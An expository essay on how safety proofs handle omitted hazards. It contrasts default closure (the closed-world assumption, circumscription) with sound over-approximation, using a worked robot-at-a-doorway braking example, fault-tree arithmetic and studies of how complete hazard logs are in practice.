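# Assuming hazards absent or assuming anything possible: default closure and sound over-approximation in safety proofs

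## What a safety proof assumes about the things it leaves out

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do some specified bad thing, such as a robot driving into someone or a program writing outside its own memory. Unlike a test, which records what the system does in a number of chosen situations, a proof covers every situation, including ones nobody thought of trying.

A safety proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and no model is complete. A model of a robot in a corridor may include the walls and the people but leave out the wet floor. The robot will still drive on the real floor, so the proof's author has to assume something about wet floors, whether or not the author realizes it. The author can treat whatever the model omits as absent, or treat everything as possible unless there is a reason to exclude it, and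 the same robot can pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

### States, behaviours and the reachable set

A *state* is a full description of the modelled system at one moment. For a robot, it might consist of the robot's position and speed and the position of each thing nearby. A *transition* is a step the model permits from one state to another. *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to one branch of program analysis, uses the example of a program that sets a counter to 0 and adds 1 while the counter is below 100. The states are the integers, the only starting state is 0, and a transition leads from each number the loop visits to the next.

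A *behaviour* (often called an "execution" or "trace") is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the transitions. The *reachable set* contains every state that appears in at least one behaviour. For the counter, these are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The number 101 is also a state of the model, but no behaviour reaches it.

Unlike the counter, which has only one behaviour, a model of a robot among people has infinitely many, because its author cannot know how the people will move and has to leave their movement open. The model allows a set of possible steps without assigning them probabilities, and a proof has to hold whichever step occurs. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) treats moving obstacles this way. In each control cycle, an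 obstacle may switch to any direction and any speed below a maximum.

A *safety property* is a claim that no behaviour of a model ever reaches a forbidden state. In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, the computer scientist Patrick Cousot draws the behaviours as curves over time and the forbidden states as a zone on the same chart. A proof shows that no curve touches the zone. If even one does, the claim is false, whatever happens later in that behaviour.

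Computer scientists use a separate term, liveness, for claims that something good will eventually happen, such as the robot reaching its goal. The distinction matters because a robot can avoid every collision by never leaving its charging station. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove liveness theorems, which show that a safe robot can still reach a waypoint or cross an intersection.

Nobody can check infinitely many behaviours one at a time, so safety proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a statement that is true in every starting state and that every transition preserves. It is therefore true in every reachable state. "The counter lies between 0 and 100" is an invariant of the small program above. For a robot among moving obstacles, the invariant of Mitsch and colleagues is that, whenever the robot is moving, its gap to any obstacle exceeds the robot's braking distance plus the distance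 the obstacle could cover while the robot brakes. This holds at the start because the robot starts at rest. It continues to hold because the controller may brake at any time but may accelerate only after checking for a larger gap that also allows for its own reaction delay. If the invariant always holds, the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving.

### World model, specification and verifier

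Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, just as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet strict standards. They call the family of approaches that could produce such guarantees *guaranteed safe AI*, and build the guarantee from three components.

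The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. If the set has only one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one, while a larger set adds nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism for human beings in particular, because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable.

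The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. The number could be the probability that the robot avoids a collision. Cousot's forbidden zone is a special case of a safety specification.

The *verifier* computes or bounds that number and produces evidence that other people can audit. The strongest evidence is a proof that the probability of failure is zero, relative to the world model. When such a proof isn't achievable, a sound upper bound on the probability may have to suffice.

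The world model makes the other two components useful. Whether a command to drive at 2 m/s is safe depends on what is in front of the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while harm depends on the outcomes. But the specification can then use only the variables, objects and kinds of event that the world model can describe, which make up its *model vocabulary*, so nobody can specify "do not hit a person" over a model that has no people in it.

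Every guarantee of this kind is therefore conditional. Mitsch and colleagues write that verification can find the bugs in a model or show that there are none, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for building safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A written model is easier to criticise than a hunch, but this helps more with some assumptions than with others. A reader can dispute a maximum walking speed given in a model, but if the model has no people in it, the reader has to notice the gap unaided.

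### Two policies towards the unlisted

*Default closure* assumes that anything the author has not listed, and cannot derive from the list, is absent. An unsafe system may therefore pass because of a *missed hazard*, a real danger that the argument never considered. *Sound over-approximation* uses a description that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly some that cannot occur. This can cause a *false alarm*, a reported danger that does not exist, and lead to a safe system being rejected.

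Default closure corresponds exactly to the closed-world assumption in logic, while the theory of over-approximation is most developed in program analysis. Cousot explains that testing can miss errors because it examines only a subset of the possible behaviours, while a sound analysis can report errors that cannot occur because it examines a superset. He is writing about tests, but the same reasoning applies to incomplete models. A model of a corridor that leaves out people contains only some of the things that can happen in the real corridor, so a verifier can miss hazards even if it searches the whole model.

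Cousot holds that a formal method may report errors that cannot occur but must not miss any that can. He therefore regards methods that explore only the beginnings of behaviours as incorrect. Dalrymple and colleagues lean the same way. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them conservatively. Those two words leave a good deal of room for disagreement about when over-approximation is required.

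### A robot at a blind doorway

A robot drives along a corridor past a doorway that its sensors cannot see into. If a person steps out, the robot first detects them 3 m away. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². Its designers want it to pass the doorway at 2 m/s. The specification requires the robot to have stopped before any contact. Mitsch and colleagues call this standard *passive safety*. It is a modest standard because it allows collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot.

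The numbers are illustrative and belong to no particular machine. The condition they must meet comes from adding three distances. Let g be the gap at first sight, v the robot's speed, r its reaction time, b its braking, and u the person's approach speed.

1. During the reaction time the robot carries on at full speed and covers v·r.
2. It then brakes for a time v/b. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b).
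3. The whole stop takes r + v/b, and in that time the person covers u·(r + v/b).

The robot stops in time if the gap is at least as large as the sum:

g ≥ v·r + v²/(2b) + u·(r + v/b)

In words, the gap must be at least the robot's stopping distance plus the person's speed times the stopping time. This is the condition that Mitsch and colleagues verify for moving obstacles, in the special case of a robot that does not accelerate while it reacts. (They require the gap to be strictly larger, which excludes the borderline case in which the robot comes to rest exactly at the moment of contact.)

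Suppose first that the model lists the walls, the door frame and the furniture, but no person. Default closure then implies that nobody is in the corridor. Everything the robot might meet stands still, so u and the third distance are both zero. At 2 m/s the robot covers 1 m while reacting and 1 m while braking. It needs 2 m and has 3 m, so the design speed passes with 1 m to spare.

If the model includes a person who may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, the proof has to cover every way of walking within that limit. It is enough to check the worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot at full speed, because any other movement closes less of the gap. The robot takes 1.5 s to stop from 2 m/s, during which the person covers 2.25 m. This raises the required gap to 4.25 m, so the design speed fails. Setting the required gap equal to 3 m and solving for v shows that the proof allows a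 speed of at most about 1.4 m/s.

| | No person listed, 2 m/s | Person at up to 1.5 m/s, robot at 2 m/s | Person at up to 1.5 m/s, robot at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Distance the robot covers | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 1.19 m |
| Distance the person covers | none | 2.25 m | 1.80 m |
| Gap needed | 2.00 m | 4.25 m | 2.99 m |
| Verdict at a gap of 3 m | passes | fails | passes |

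The failure in the middle column corresponds to a specific behaviour of the model. Half a second after first sight, the robot has covered 1 m and the person 0.75 m, leaving 1.25 m between them. The robot then begins to brake, but the person keeps walking, and they collide about 0.4 s later with the robot still moving at roughly 1.2 m/s.

Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in u. Whether the robot is safe at 2 m/s depends on who uses the doorway, which neither proof addresses. If the door leads to a busy office, the first calculation leaves out a real hazard. If it leads to a cupboard that has been empty and locked for years, the second result is a false alarm, and the robot slows down by 0.6 m/s unnecessarily every time it passes.

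The second model isn't purely cautious either. It over-approximates the person's movement by allowing any direction and any speed up to 1.5 m/s, but it excludes running and assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² on this floor. Most real models mix the two policies in this way, so it makes more sense to ask which policy applies to each item than which one the whole proof follows.

The loss of speed can be much larger than in this example. Mitsch and colleagues calculate top speeds for a robot passing through a door with an obstacle 0.25 m away. With acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.05 s, the robot may travel at 0.61 m/s if obstacles never move and 0.12 m/s if they may move at up to 1 m/s. With acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.1 s, it may travel at 0.63 m/s among stationary obstacles, but its highest provable speed is zero if obstacles may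 move at 2 m/s.

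## The case for assuming that nothing unlisted interferes

A delivery robot is useless if it can be proved safe only when it stands still. Default closure avoids this by letting designers ignore anything they have no reason to expect. The best arguments for it come from logicians who worked on artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s. They wanted programs to plan using everyday knowledge, and found that they couldn't even write that knowledge down without assuming that most unlisted things are absent.

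### The rowboat and the potato

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy considers what someone must know to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks have to be present and unbroken, and they have to fit each other. Each condition added to the rule for using a rowboat makes the rule harder to apply, yet anyone can still think of one that is missing. Nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended effect, which McCarthy calls the *qualification problem*.

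McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but the man points out that it doesn't exclude one. If bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. He makes no logical mistake, because nothing in the puzzle implies that the boat will work.

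McCarthy considers it cheating to add a sentence to the puzzle stating that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve the puzzle without one and a theory of their reasoning ought to explain how. He also doubts that probabilities would help. Someone has to think of the sea monster before giving it a low probability, and people normally settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before any monster occurs to them. Numerical risk estimates have the same limitation, since they leave out any hazard that nobody thought of.

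Michael Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), discusses the field's standard example, a driver who starts a car without first looking for a potato in the tail pipe, which would stop the engine from starting. Even looking first wouldn't guarantee that the engine starts, because the tail pipe could become blocked while the driver walks to the car's front door and sits down. If "no potato in the tail pipe" were an ordinary precondition, which the driver had to verify before counting on the engine, nobody could ever plan to drive anywhere.

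### The closed-world assumption

The first exact version of default closure came from work on databases. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) describes a school with four teachers and three students, whose database lists four pairs of a teacher and a student they teach. Ordinary logic cannot determine from this list which teachers do not teach student B, because a missing entry proves nothing. The school would also have to record the eight pairs in which the teacher does not teach the student. In most databases such negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, and storing them all may be impractical.

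Reiter's *closed-world assumption* supplies them automatically. A basic fact is a statement that a relation holds between named things, such as "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". For every basic fact that the database does not imply, the rule adds the negation of that fact. Writing DB for the database, P(c) for a basic fact and ⊬ for "does not prove", the closed database is

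DB ∪ { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

If the airline's database has no entry for flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, and no rule that implies one, a user can conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities.

Reiter acknowledges that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain", but he thinks most applications justify that presumption. An airline's timetable is a good example, because the airline itself decides which flights exist. Engineers don't decide which hazards exist, so a floor may be wet even if they left that hazard off their list.

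The programming language Prolog uses a closely related rule, *negation as failure*. A program treats "not P" as true if every attempt to prove P fails. This avoids storing negative facts, but it works reliably only when the rules aren't circular. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a rule that makes a statement true if the program can't prove it. If that rule is taken as the full definition of the statement, the result is a contradiction, because the statement is true exactly when it is false.

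The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction from consistent information. Reiter's example is a database containing only "A or B". The database implies neither A nor B on its own, so the assumption adds both "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B".

Suppose a maintenance log records that either the left or the right brake of a robot is faulty. Neither fault can be proved from the log, so the closed-world assumption adds that each brake works, which contradicts the log. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer could then prove that the robot is safe. Reiter shows that the assumption cannot cause such a contradiction in a consistent *Horn* database, in which no statement lists two or more positive facts as alternatives. But mechanics often know that one of several parts has failed without knowing which, and a Horn database cannot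 record that.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's own method, *circumscription*, avoids this difficulty. It uses a predicate for whatever could prevent an action from working. McCarthy calls it "prevents", while later authors usually write Ab, for "abnormal". One can then state that a boat will carry people across a river unless something is abnormal, and conjecture that the only abnormal things are those the known facts require to be abnormal.

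Let A(Ab) stand for the known facts about abnormality, and let A(Φ) stand for the same facts with some other condition Φ in place of Ab. For every condition Φ, circumscription adds the statement

[ A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Ab(x)) ] → ∀x (Ab(x) → Φ(x))

Under the formula, if Φ fits all the known facts about abnormality and everything satisfying Φ is abnormal, then everything abnormal satisfies Φ. So if a small set of abnormal things accounts for the facts, nothing outside that set is abnormal.

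McCarthy works through the formula for a program that moves toy blocks, and the same steps apply to the boat. Suppose the known facts are these:

- If an oar is missing, that is abnormal: OarMissing → Ab(oar).
- If the hull leaks, that is abnormal: Leak → Ab(leak).
- No oar is missing and the hull does not leak.

There is also a rule that the boat crosses if nothing is abnormal. This rule stays outside the formula until the end.

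1. Let Φ be a condition that nothing satisfies. Choosing it amounts to guessing that nothing is abnormal.
2. Put Φ in place of Ab in the facts. The first becomes "if an oar is missing, then something false is true". This holds, because no oar is missing. The fact about the leak holds for the same reason.
3. Everything that satisfies Φ is abnormal, trivially, because nothing satisfies Φ.
4. Both conditions of the formula therefore hold, and it follows that everything abnormal satisfies Φ. Since nothing satisfies Φ, nothing is abnormal.
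5. By the rule for using the boat, the boat crosses.

Step 4 excludes every unlisted obstacle, including sea monsters and anything else someone might think of later. Listed obstacles get stricter treatment. If the facts didn't settle whether the hull leaks, step 2 would fail, and the traveller would have to inspect the hull or make a second conjecture that it is sound. A designer who lists fewer hazards therefore has less to check, which is a drawback in a method of proving safety.

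If we add the fact that a sea monster in the river is abnormal, written Ab(monster), the condition that nothing satisfies no longer works in step 2, because substituting it for Ab makes the new fact false. The smallest condition that fits is "x is the monster". The formula now implies that the monster is the only obstacle, and it no longer follows that the boat crosses, even though all the earlier facts are unchanged.

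In ordinary logic, a proof stays valid when premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. Reasoning is *non-monotonic* if a new fact can require withdrawing an earlier conclusion. According to the survey *Defeasible Reasoning*, AI researchers rediscovered this kind of reasoning around 1980, unaware that philosophers had studied it for decades.

Circumscription also handles "A or B" better. McCarthy applies it to the statement that A is a block or B is a block, and concludes that either A is the only block or B is the only block. The same reasoning implies that exactly one brake is faulty in the brake example. This is consistent, but the maintenance log was also compatible with two faulty brakes, so circumscription has excluded the most dangerous case without evidence against it.

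McCarthy notes that the same facts can also lead to different conclusions if the author expresses them with different predicates, and he compares the choice to choosing coordinates in physics. But changing coordinates doesn't alter what happens in physics, whereas two engineers who agree on every fact could disagree about whether a machine is safe because they described it in different terms.

### The Yale shooting problem

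Circumscription can also fail to select the scenario its author had in mind. In logic, a *model* of the stated facts is a complete scenario in which they are all true, which is a different sense of the word from "world model". A model is *minimal* if removing some of its abnormalities and changing nothing else never gives another model. McCarthy proves that anything derived by circumscription is true in every minimal model. If the minimal models disagree, circumscription supports only what they have in common.

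Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, show how easily this happens. They wanted to express that facts tend to remain true. A person who wakes up and eats breakfast is still awake afterwards, and nobody wants to write a separate rule for every fact that breakfast leaves unchanged. The *frame problem* is how to avoid writing all those rules. McCarthy had proposed a single rule, that every fact remains true after every event unless something is abnormal, and used circumscription to minimize abnormalities.

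Hanks and McDermott tested this on a short story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the person, which counts as an abnormality because the fact "alive" does not survive the event. The rules mention no effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded and the person should die. But the facts have two minimal models:

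| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | "alive" does not survive the shot |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | "loaded" does not survive the wait |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason. This adds one abnormality but removes another, since a shot from an unloaded gun does no harm. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the person is either alive or dead, which we already knew. Hanks and McDermott show that two rival non-monotonic logics, one by Reiter and one by McDermott and Jon Doyle, have the same problem.

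An inconclusive answer is at least harmless, but Reiter suggested that a reasoner choose one such scenario and rely on it until new information forces a change. A reasoner who chose the unintended scenario would conclude that it is safe to fire, and the rules would give no reason to reject that choice.

Many researchers proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham preferred models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which rules out the gun that unloads itself. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. Hanks and McDermott had already objected to repairs that build a special criterion into circumscription, whose original attraction was that one simple rule would minimise abnormalities correctly in any subject. If an author has to choose a different criterion for each problem and justify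 it separately, the conclusions depend mainly on that criterion. An auditor of such a safety argument would therefore have to check the criterion too.

The same difficulty affects the qualification problem, as Thielscher explains with a robot that has a block and some glue. The robot should be able to move the block or glue it to the table, but it should not be able to move the block after gluing it. Simple minimisation also permits a model in which the block is immovable from the start for no known reason, so the robot cannot glue it and no abnormality arises later. Other minimal models have a broken gripper or unusable glue. No single action is possible in every one of these models, so a robot that relied only on what they have in common would do nothing, which is the paralysis that default closure was supposed to prevent.

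Thielscher's repair is to minimise only abnormalities with no known cause. Gluing a block causes it to be immovable, so a glued block no longer counts against a model. A block that is immovable without a cause still does. The robot assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start or becomes abnormal later without a cause. The intended conclusions about the block and the glue then follow.

Thielscher's robot assumes away only the troubles that it has no reason to expect. If it exposes its glue to the air, the glue may or may not dry out. The designers have listed both outcomes, so the robot cannot assume that the glue will stay usable, and it can no longer conclude that it will be able to glue anything. Mitsch and colleagues use the same nondeterminism for moving obstacles.

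### Acting on a conjecture and recovering from failure

The main defence of default closure is that an agent can't act without it. An agent that waited for a complete list of conditions would never cross the river or start the car, and trying to complete the list wouldn't make it any safer. Thielscher accepts that a plan that relies on default closure cannot guarantee success, but he thinks it can still be perfectly reasonable.

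For McCarthy, the conclusion is a conjecture that the known facts include all the relevant ones. In a puzzle the conjecture is always correct, because by convention nothing unmentioned matters. Someone who met the missionaries and cannibals beside a real river would treat it as a hypothesis. A program can act on such a hypothesis at once, or it can first look for facts that would change the plan. Looking first lets the designer match the effort of checking to the stakes, although McCarthy gives no rule for when to stop.

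An agent can also learn from failure, because it can withdraw the conclusion. Suppose Thielscher's robot tries to move a block that looks free, and the block doesn't move. The robot gives up its assumption that everything is normal and deduces that either the block is immovable or its gripper is broken. If the designers have specified that gripper faults are more likely, it prefers that explanation. When a block lands on the table instead of at its destination, the robot first assumes an accidental slip and tries again. After a second failure, it concludes that it cannot carry this block.

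Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX* (2001), built this reasoning into FLUX, a programming language for controlling robots. The program works in a loop:

1. It makes a plan on the assumption that nothing unexpected will interfere.
2. The robot carries out the plan one action at a time, and the program monitors the result of each.
3. If an action fails, the program searches for an explanation that fits everything observed so far, starting with the most likely.
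4. It adds the explanation to its description of the current state and makes a new plan.

If every action succeeds, the assumption requires no extra computation. Martin and Thielscher tried the program on a LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices, shown as bright markers on a cardboard floor plan. In the run they describe, the robot missed a marker long before anything appeared to be wrong. The program later worked this out from the record of earlier actions, inferred where the robot actually was, and replanned the deliveries.

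This shows that an agent can make a default assumption, discover that it was false and carry on. The evidence is modest because Martin and Thielscher report no success rates and defined only two kinds of abnormality for the delivery task. The program also looks mainly for explanations that involve a single abnormality. The cause of a failure may remain unknown, but its effect must be of a kind the designers listed, such as "the gripper does not work". The agent can therefore correct a false assumption only if its model already has the concepts needed to describe what went wrong.

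### When the first exception does irreversible harm

The failures in these examples are minor compared with hitting a person. A dropped block lies on the table until the robot picks it up again, and a missed marker leads to a detour.

If its model contains no people, the robot at the blind doorway concludes that the corridor is empty. It can withdraw that conclusion as soon as it detects someone, but by then it is too close to stop from 2 m/s if the person keeps walking towards it. After the collision, a program like FLUX with a suitable vocabulary might correctly explain what happened and plan a slower route.

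An agent can safely rely on a retractable assumption only if it discovers any exception while it still has a safe way out. At 1.4 m/s, the robot could plan its deliveries as if the corridor were empty and still stop for anyone who appeared. To prove that it can stop, however, its designers have to over-approximate how people move rather than rely on the default it uses to choose a route.

McCarthy's railway example comes closest to addressing irreversible harm. A traveller wants to catch a train at a station on the far side of the tracks. If a train might be coming, the traveller should take the bridge instead of walking across the tracks, but shouldn't conclude that a train is coming, because that would mean being too late to catch it and giving up. McCarthy adds that circumscription doesn't deal with possibility directly and may not handle this case satisfactorily. So he doesn't assume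 danger absent by default when a known hazard could kill someone. But the traveller takes the bridge only because the traveller knows about trains, and no comparable rule protects against a hazard missing from the list.

A safety argument that uses default closure makes two claims. The first is a theorem that the robot is safe if the listed obstacles are the only ones, and no later discovery can refute it. The second is a conjecture that the list is complete, and a rigorous proof of the first claim is not evidence for the second. McCarthy observes that "a tool works unless something prevents it", taken literally, asserts only that the tool works unless it doesn't. He values the sentence because it prompts people to form a plan. But an auditor deciding whether a machine may operate near people needs evidence that nothing important is missing from the list. An airline has such evidence about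 its own flights. Designers who want to rely on default closure where one mistake could kill someone need a comparable reason to trust their hazard list, and logic alone can't provide it.

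## The case for hazard lists in safety engineering

Safety engineers don't have complete hazard lists, but they have spent decades learning to make good ones. They generate the list by a fixed procedure, ask others to look for gaps, and add to it when something unexpected happens. This practice is the best reason to rely on default closure around dangerous machines.

Engineers usually keep the list in a *hazard log*, a database of everything they have identified that could cause harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how carmakers apply ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles. The carmakers identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each one and add protections until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. They then consider the vehicle safe. This last step depends on the closed-world assumption, because the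 conclusion is about the whole vehicle and all the evidence concerns hazards on the list.

### Four ways of generating a list

VTT, Finland's technical research centre, reviewed four methods of hazard analysis for control systems in nuclear plants: HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees and STPA. Each method starts from a different model of the system, and that model largely determines which hazards the method can reveal.

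*HAZOP* is short for "hazard and operability study". Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace it to the chemical industry, from which it spread to other fields. A team goes through the design part by part. It takes a quantity that matters there, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with a fixed set of *guide words*. "No" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team then asks what could cause that and what would happen next. For the braking of a delivery robot, the usual seven guide words might give these deviations:

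| Guide word | Deviation in braking |
|---|---|
| No | The robot doesn't brake |
| More | It brakes so hard that its load falls off |
| Less | It brakes too weakly |
| As well as | It brakes and swerves |
| Part of | Only one wheel brakes |
| Reverse | It speeds up |
| Other than | It opens its lid instead of braking |

The guide words make a team consider deviations that nobody would otherwise have raised, but they don't supply the causes. A team considering "less braking" will identify a wet floor as a cause only if someone thinks of it. The guide words also apply only to the quantities the team has chosen, so they won't lead the team to consider a battery fire if nobody lists battery temperature.

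In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each part of a machine or step of a procedure could fail and what the effect would be. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are only rankings, so their product has no clear meaning. For example, a failure with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 gets the same product as one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3, if both are equally hard to detect.

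FMEA lists the ways parts can fail, and this is a bigger limitation for a safety proof. At the blind doorway, the robot hits the person even though its sensors, brakes and software all work as designed, so a list of part failures doesn't include that collision.

To build a *fault tree*, engineers write the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. They then break down each event in the same way until they reach events whose frequency they can estimate. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, while an "and" gate means that all of them must happen together. The tree captures combinations of failures that an analysis of one part at a time tends to miss. But its branches come from the engineers' knowledge, and the method does not show whether any are missing.

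*STPA*, or system-theoretic process analysis, is a newer method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT. It starts from a diagram showing what controls what and the feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it; gives it when it shouldn't; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. This can uncover the doorway collision, in which the robot gives the command to brake too late even though no part has failed. It can also uncover the wet floor, but only if the diagram includes the cleaners as well as the robot's own computer and wheels.

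Engineers disagree about whether any such method can be complete. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They argue that HAZOP and FMEA don't guarantee completeness and that only a whole-system approach can. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a reply on a safety engineering mailing list, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, since any decent method comes with a test of *relative* completeness.

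Ladkin has a point, because a HAZOP team can prove that it applied all seven guide words to every quantity on its agenda. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) gives the example of operator errors in a chemical plant, which analysts can list completely because an operator can interact with the plant in only a limited number of ways. But these checks show completeness only relative to the description the team started with, which may lack the terms needed to express some hazards.

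### A fault tree with one cause missing

A missing entry can make a large difference to a calculated risk. Suppose the accident at the top of the tree is "the robot fails to stop in time", and the engineers list three ways it can happen:

- The brake jams, at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The software fails to send the braking command, at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The main power fails, at 10⁻⁴ per hour, *and* the backup battery is flat at that moment, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying these gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

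Any of the three is enough, so the engineers add the rates (which is very nearly exact when the events are rare):

(4 + 3 + 3) × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one failure in 10 million hours. Lees (1982) notes that once chemical engineers began to calculate accident frequencies from fault trees, they needed a risk criterion to compare those frequencies with. If the criterion here is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the robot passes, because its failure rate is a tenth of the limit.

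Now suppose that cleaners mop the corridor, and that about once in 100,000 hours the robot has to stop on a wet patch and slides. Nobody included this in the tree. The true rate is

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about 100 times the stated one, and the robot fails the criterion by a factor of ten. The engineers never judged the wet floor to be unlikely. Because it has no branch, it adds nothing to the sum, exactly as if it were impossible.

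Allowing for error in the listed rates doesn't solve the problem. If all three contributions were ten times higher than the engineers thought, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, still only a tenth of the true rate. Improving the listed parts doesn't help much either. Halving every listed contribution would halve the stated risk but reduce the true risk by about 0.5%.

At the "and" gate, the engineers multiply the probabilities of the two power failures, which is correct only if the failures are independent. They have therefore also assumed that no unlisted event, such as water getting into the housing, disables both supplies at once.

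### How complete hazard lists are in practice

Taylor and colleagues distinguish two measures of completeness, the share of risk sources that an analysis finds and the share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss, that it covers. The robot's fault tree contains three of the four ways to fail, so it is 75% complete by number, but it covers about 1% of the risk if every failure does the same damage. Most studies count hazards, so an analysis can score high and still omit a serious one.

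Taylor and colleagues also checked their methods on a new unit for distilling methanol mixtures at a Danish chemical company. Three people spent two six-hour days on the main HAZOP, and two people spent another two days on operator errors. The team still added some of the safety equipment only after checks during commissioning, because they had overlooked the need for it in the initial analysis. They had also chosen from the start to exclude incidents during repair and maintenance.

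A larger test came from the UK Ministry of Defence, which paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same piece of vehicle-mounted equipment. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, describe how independent safety auditors compared the two hazard logs. Both contractors had experienced safety engineers, worked to the same safety standard and spent similar amounts of time. One log had 40 hazards and the other 41, and 35 were on both. The hazards that only one contractor listed included ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

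Two lists also allow an estimate of how many hazards neither contains. Biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch have tags. Caseley and colleagues treat the hazards in the first log as the tagged fish. The second log lists 41 hazards, including 35 of the first log's 40, or 87.5%. If it also contains 87.5% of all hazards, there are 41 / 0.875, or about 47. The two logs together contain 46, so the contractors would have missed about one.

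*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a much worse result at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, analysed the service on the same day. One spent two hours on a structured brainstorm called SWIFT, and the other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. Only 17 of the 61 risks from the brainstorm had a full match among the 72 from the FMEA. None of the 12 risks the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match in the brainstorm.

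| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseley and colleagues, midway through the phase | 45 | 33 | 22 | 68 |
| Caseley and colleagues, end of the phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 47 |
| Potts and colleagues, counting partial matches as half | 61 | 72 | about 23 | 190 |

Experience and time probably explain much of the difference. None of the hospital participants had used such methods before, and nine of the ten thought the process needed more time. The defence logs also matched much less midway through the phase than at the end. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, since a different auditor did the second comparison and had to judge which hazards matched.

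All three estimates are probably too low. As Caseley and colleagues point out, the method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. But the obvious ones turn up on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. The method also doesn't count hazards that neither team could have found. In the hospital study, both groups worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations of incidents there had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but left this hazard out because it didn't fit the structure of the process.

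Comparing a list with actual accidents avoids some of these problems. Caseley and colleagues report Suokas's earlier finding that HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In 2009, two hospital teams carried out an FMEA for two antibiotics given by drip, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists with incidents reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses.

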